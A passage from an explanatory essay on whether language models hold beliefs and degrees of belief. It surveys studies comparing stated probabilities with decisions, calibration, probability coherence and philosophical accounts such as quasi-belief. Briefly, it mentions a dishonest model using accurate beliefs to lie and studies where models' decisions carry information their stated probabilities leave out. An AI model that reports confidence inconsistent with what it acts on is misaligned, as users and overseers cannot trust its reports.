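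Uniformity is more a matter of convenience. If a model represented truth one way for cities and another way for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would allow that it had beliefs in some sense, but we would find it harder to read its beliefs about anything new. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence that models do this: the activity pattern separating true from false claims about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences. Such differences seem a poor reason to deny that a model has beliefs, since Anna's brain may not store all her beliefs the same way either.

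Use is the hardest standard to test, and probably the most important. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one to someone who wants to save money. Researchers then alter the activity that seems to represent "75 is bigger than 50", to make the model treat that claim as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, it was using that activity as a belief. But the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals, so greater accuracy might help an honest model give better advice and a dishonest one lie more effectively.

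### Sixteen questions and one number

In 2026, Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, returned to behaviour, with a much larger set of choices than a few bets. They tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, based on data from an American health survey;
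- whether a given player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game in which players have secret roles, based on what another player had seen;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder asked the model for a probability in some prompts and a decision in others. In several of the decision prompts, they expressed the same choice in different ways. They might tell the model to recommend a kidney test if the probability of disease is above 1/3, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or offer it a bet at 2 to 1 on the disease. In each version, someone who maximises expected utility would recommend the test or take the bet if the probability of disease, p, is above 1/3. For the bet, the expected gain per pound staked is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is more than 1/3.

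Their statistical model allows the language model to choose somewhat erratically. When it has to predict choices for a new kind of prompt, the formula, leaving out any constant bias, comes to

odds of acting = (odds of disease / odds at the threshold)^β.

Here β measures how sharply the choices respond to the degree of belief. Suppose the degree of belief in disease is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. The corresponding odds are 1 and 1/2, so their ratio is 2. A language model with β = 1 would recommend the test with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time, and one with β = 5 would do so with odds of 32 to 1, or 97% of the time.

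Smolin and Wilder estimated the number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions were good in all three areas. They put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained between 60% and 90% of the variation. They were also good for types of prompt and subject areas that weren't used in the fit. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

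This is strong evidence against the idea that a capable model's stated probability is just text, unconnected to anything else the model does. It also partly answers the complaint about measurement, because Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good guides to the underlying number, particularly in more capable models.

But the method uses the model's stated probabilities to set the scale of that number. Suppose one model halves its odds whenever it reports them but otherwise follows instructions, and another reports its odds correctly but treats a missed case as twice as bad as the prompt specifies. Both would give the same answers to every prompt. As with the plain robot and the flood robot, a difference in desires hides a difference in belief. The method also doesn't show how a model arrived at its answers. A fixed formula that scored patients by age and blood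 pressure, then used the score for every decision, would pass easily.

The results help explain some apparent contradictions. A model might put an event at 60% but refuse a bet on it at 2 to 1, although the bet has an expected gain of 80p for every pound staked. Smolin and Wilder found much less of this in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the stated probability and the bet sometimes seemed to come from the same underlying number on different scales, so these models may have opinions but be bad at converting them into odds.

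*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* looks for information that a model uses but doesn't report. In four medical settings, the researchers asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a clinical decision about the same patient, so that neither answer could influence the other. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small for the strongest models. A model that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would have no such gap, so the researchers also checked whether decisions shifted in a sensible direction as the stated probability rose.

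Another way to compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices is to offer it different kinds of deal that become worth taking at the same probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) averages five stated probabilities for an event and compares the result with the model's decisions about bets, insurance and contracts. With a threshold of 25%, for instance, insurance would cost 100 and pay out 400 if the event happened, while a bet on the event would risk 100 to win 300. A model whose average is 40% should accept both. If it buys the insurance but refuses the bet, either it is responding to the wording or it avoids gambling, and more deals would be needed to tell which.

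### Calibration and forecasting

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, which encouraged others to treat the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster who says "60%" on four days in ten and "10%" on the other six can also be calibrated. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome is lower for the second forecaster (0.15, compared with 0.21 for the first) because the second can partly tell wet days from dry ones.

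Exam questions are also a weak test because the answers may be in the model's training text. Forecasts of real events avoid this problem if the events happen after training ends. If a model's forecasts of such events are both calibrated and informative, it must have combined what it learnt to suit the new question, rather than simply repeating a number that somebody wrote down. But a formula fitted to past weather can also forecast well, so forecasting success is better evidence that a probability is good than that it is a belief. To find out whether it is a belief, we have to see whether the model uses the forecast for anything.

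### Do the probabilities fit together?

Models might also give good probabilities one at a time that contradict each other. Suppose a model puts rain at 30%, and gives Anna's train a 60% chance of being late if it rains and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Under the law of total probability, it should put the chance of a late train at

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32.

If a model's probabilities break a law of probability, at least one of them must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports a test of one such law on seven frontier models, using variables that each model had to infer from the text. The most coherent model was about 4.5 times as coherent as the least. Whether a model kept contradicting itself depended on the particular question, not on how long the model had reasoned, and persistent contradiction was a sign that its answer was wrong. Measuring coherence is therefore useful even to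 someone with no interest in whether models have beliefs.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measured models' individual and conditional probabilities and checked whether they were coherent. For every model and subject tested, at most 0.21% of the pairs were perfectly coherent, but a typical pair needed only modest changes to become so. If degrees of belief required perfect coherence, almost nothing would have them, probably including people, who tend to answer in round numbers. The size of the change needed is more informative, as it was for the robot whose planner and warning program disagreed about the bridge.

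*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a model's reported probabilities contradict each other, either its beliefs break the rules of probability or the method of measuring them doesn't capture them accurately. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence that it knows who directed *Fight Club*, and 80% confidence that, if it is right about that, it knows where he was born. If it needs both facts to say where the director was born, its confidence in that answer should be about 72%, ignoring lucky guesses, so reporting 95% would be a contradiction. Asking each question in a different way would help to identify the cause. If the contradiction disappears, the wording probably caused it.

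In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models' probability judgements were often incoherent, in systematic ways that resembled people's mistakes. They suggested that sampling might explain both. Their result is now a less useful guide to language models in general, because models differed so much in the 2026 tests. But people's judgements are incoherent too, so incoherence is a poor reason to deny that models have degrees of belief unless we also deny that people have them.

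A model's incoherence may come from its training text rather than from a failure of reasoning. Internet text contains contradictions, and a model that learns to predict it well will learn to reproduce them. Hofweber and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, so that they could control how incoherent the text was. The more incoherent the text, the more incoherent the model's internal probabilities appeared to be. But when the researchers edited the model to give it new information, its other probabilities were far from what the rules for updating require.

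### Belief, imitation or something in between

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether they show that models have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the view that they do. It treats the fact that we ordinarily attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models as a reason to think they have such states, as long as we understand the states in an undemanding way and there is no better argument against it. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for evidence beyond ordinary usage, namely internal representations and dispositions to act.

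The most convincing evidence for degrees of belief would combine these two. Researchers would alter whatever seems to represent a model's confidence that a patient has kidney disease, then check the stated probability, the bet and the recommendation. If all three moved together by suitable amounts, the model would be behaving like the urn counter after someone changed its odds. If only the stated probability moved, the alteration would have changed the model's reports of its confidence but not whatever guides its decisions.

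A sceptic might say that a model only imitates the way people talk about confidence, since it can learn from their writing when to say "I'm 90% sure". *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further and argues that a model's words have no literal meaning, because it can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, though we can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. If this is right, a model that writes "90%" isn't reporting anything, although it might still have an internal state that works like a degree of belief.

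Imitation would be the better explanation if a model's stated confidence followed the tone of the conversation instead of the evidence. Suppose researchers rewrite a patient's notes in a more assured style without changing the facts. If the stated probability jumps from 40% to 90% and the model's decisions stay the same, the number is probably just a way of talking. Smolin and Wilder's results count against the imitation explanation for capable models, at least in the areas they studied, because the stated probabilities predicted decisions in separate prompts. The model could still be imitating a person whose decisions fit their stated probabilities, but to do that for a new patient, it has to work out what the person would conclude from the evidence. If it then acts on that conclusion, there is much less difference between imitating a judgement and making one.

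That reply suggests that the beliefs may instead belong to a character. When a novelist writes a detective who suspects the butler, the suspicion is the detective's, and the novelist may know that the butler is innocent. On this view, a model that answers as a helpful assistant is also writing a character, and the 0.75 is how confident the character is.

We could test whether an opinion belongs to a language model or only to the character it is playing by asking it to act as a gullible player in the game Werewolf. Its votes, bets and stated probabilities should all move towards what a gullible player would think. If they did, that would show that a character can have a consistent set of opinions. The harder part is to look inside the model for a separate estimate of who the werewolf is, one that stays the same whichever character the model plays. If researchers found such an estimate, and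 altering it changed how the model wrote every character, we would have reason to attribute it to the model itself. If a careful search found only the current character's opinion, it would be more natural to say that the opinion belongs only to the character.

Smolin and Wilder began to investigate who or what has the belief, though they don't claim to have settled the question. They let a model begin reasoning about a case, split the run into several branches that continued separately, and compared the degrees of belief at the end of each. They found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned. Two runs of the same model can therefore reach different opinions about the same patient, and in such cases it is useful to attribute the opinion to the run rather than to the model in general.

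Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also thinks that we aren't talking to the model in general. He argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, and that this entity has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as believing it. The term deliberately leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. If a model acts as though a patient probably has kidney disease, we can say that it quasi-believes this and then ask whether its treatment plan makes sense.

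Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we could say the same of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between it and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. Chalmers has a fairly good answer for degrees of belief, because attributing a probability to ELIZA wouldn't help us predict its stock replies, while attributing one to a capable model helps us predict a whole range of answers. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's tests fall between the two, which suggests that having quasi-beliefs is a matter of degree.

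Congdon also thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. More behavioural tests can't settle this, because a quasi-believer behaves like a believer by definition. Further experiments on the model's internal activity could settle it for a functionalist who cares about inner workings, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would accept the results and still say the model has only a quasi-belief.
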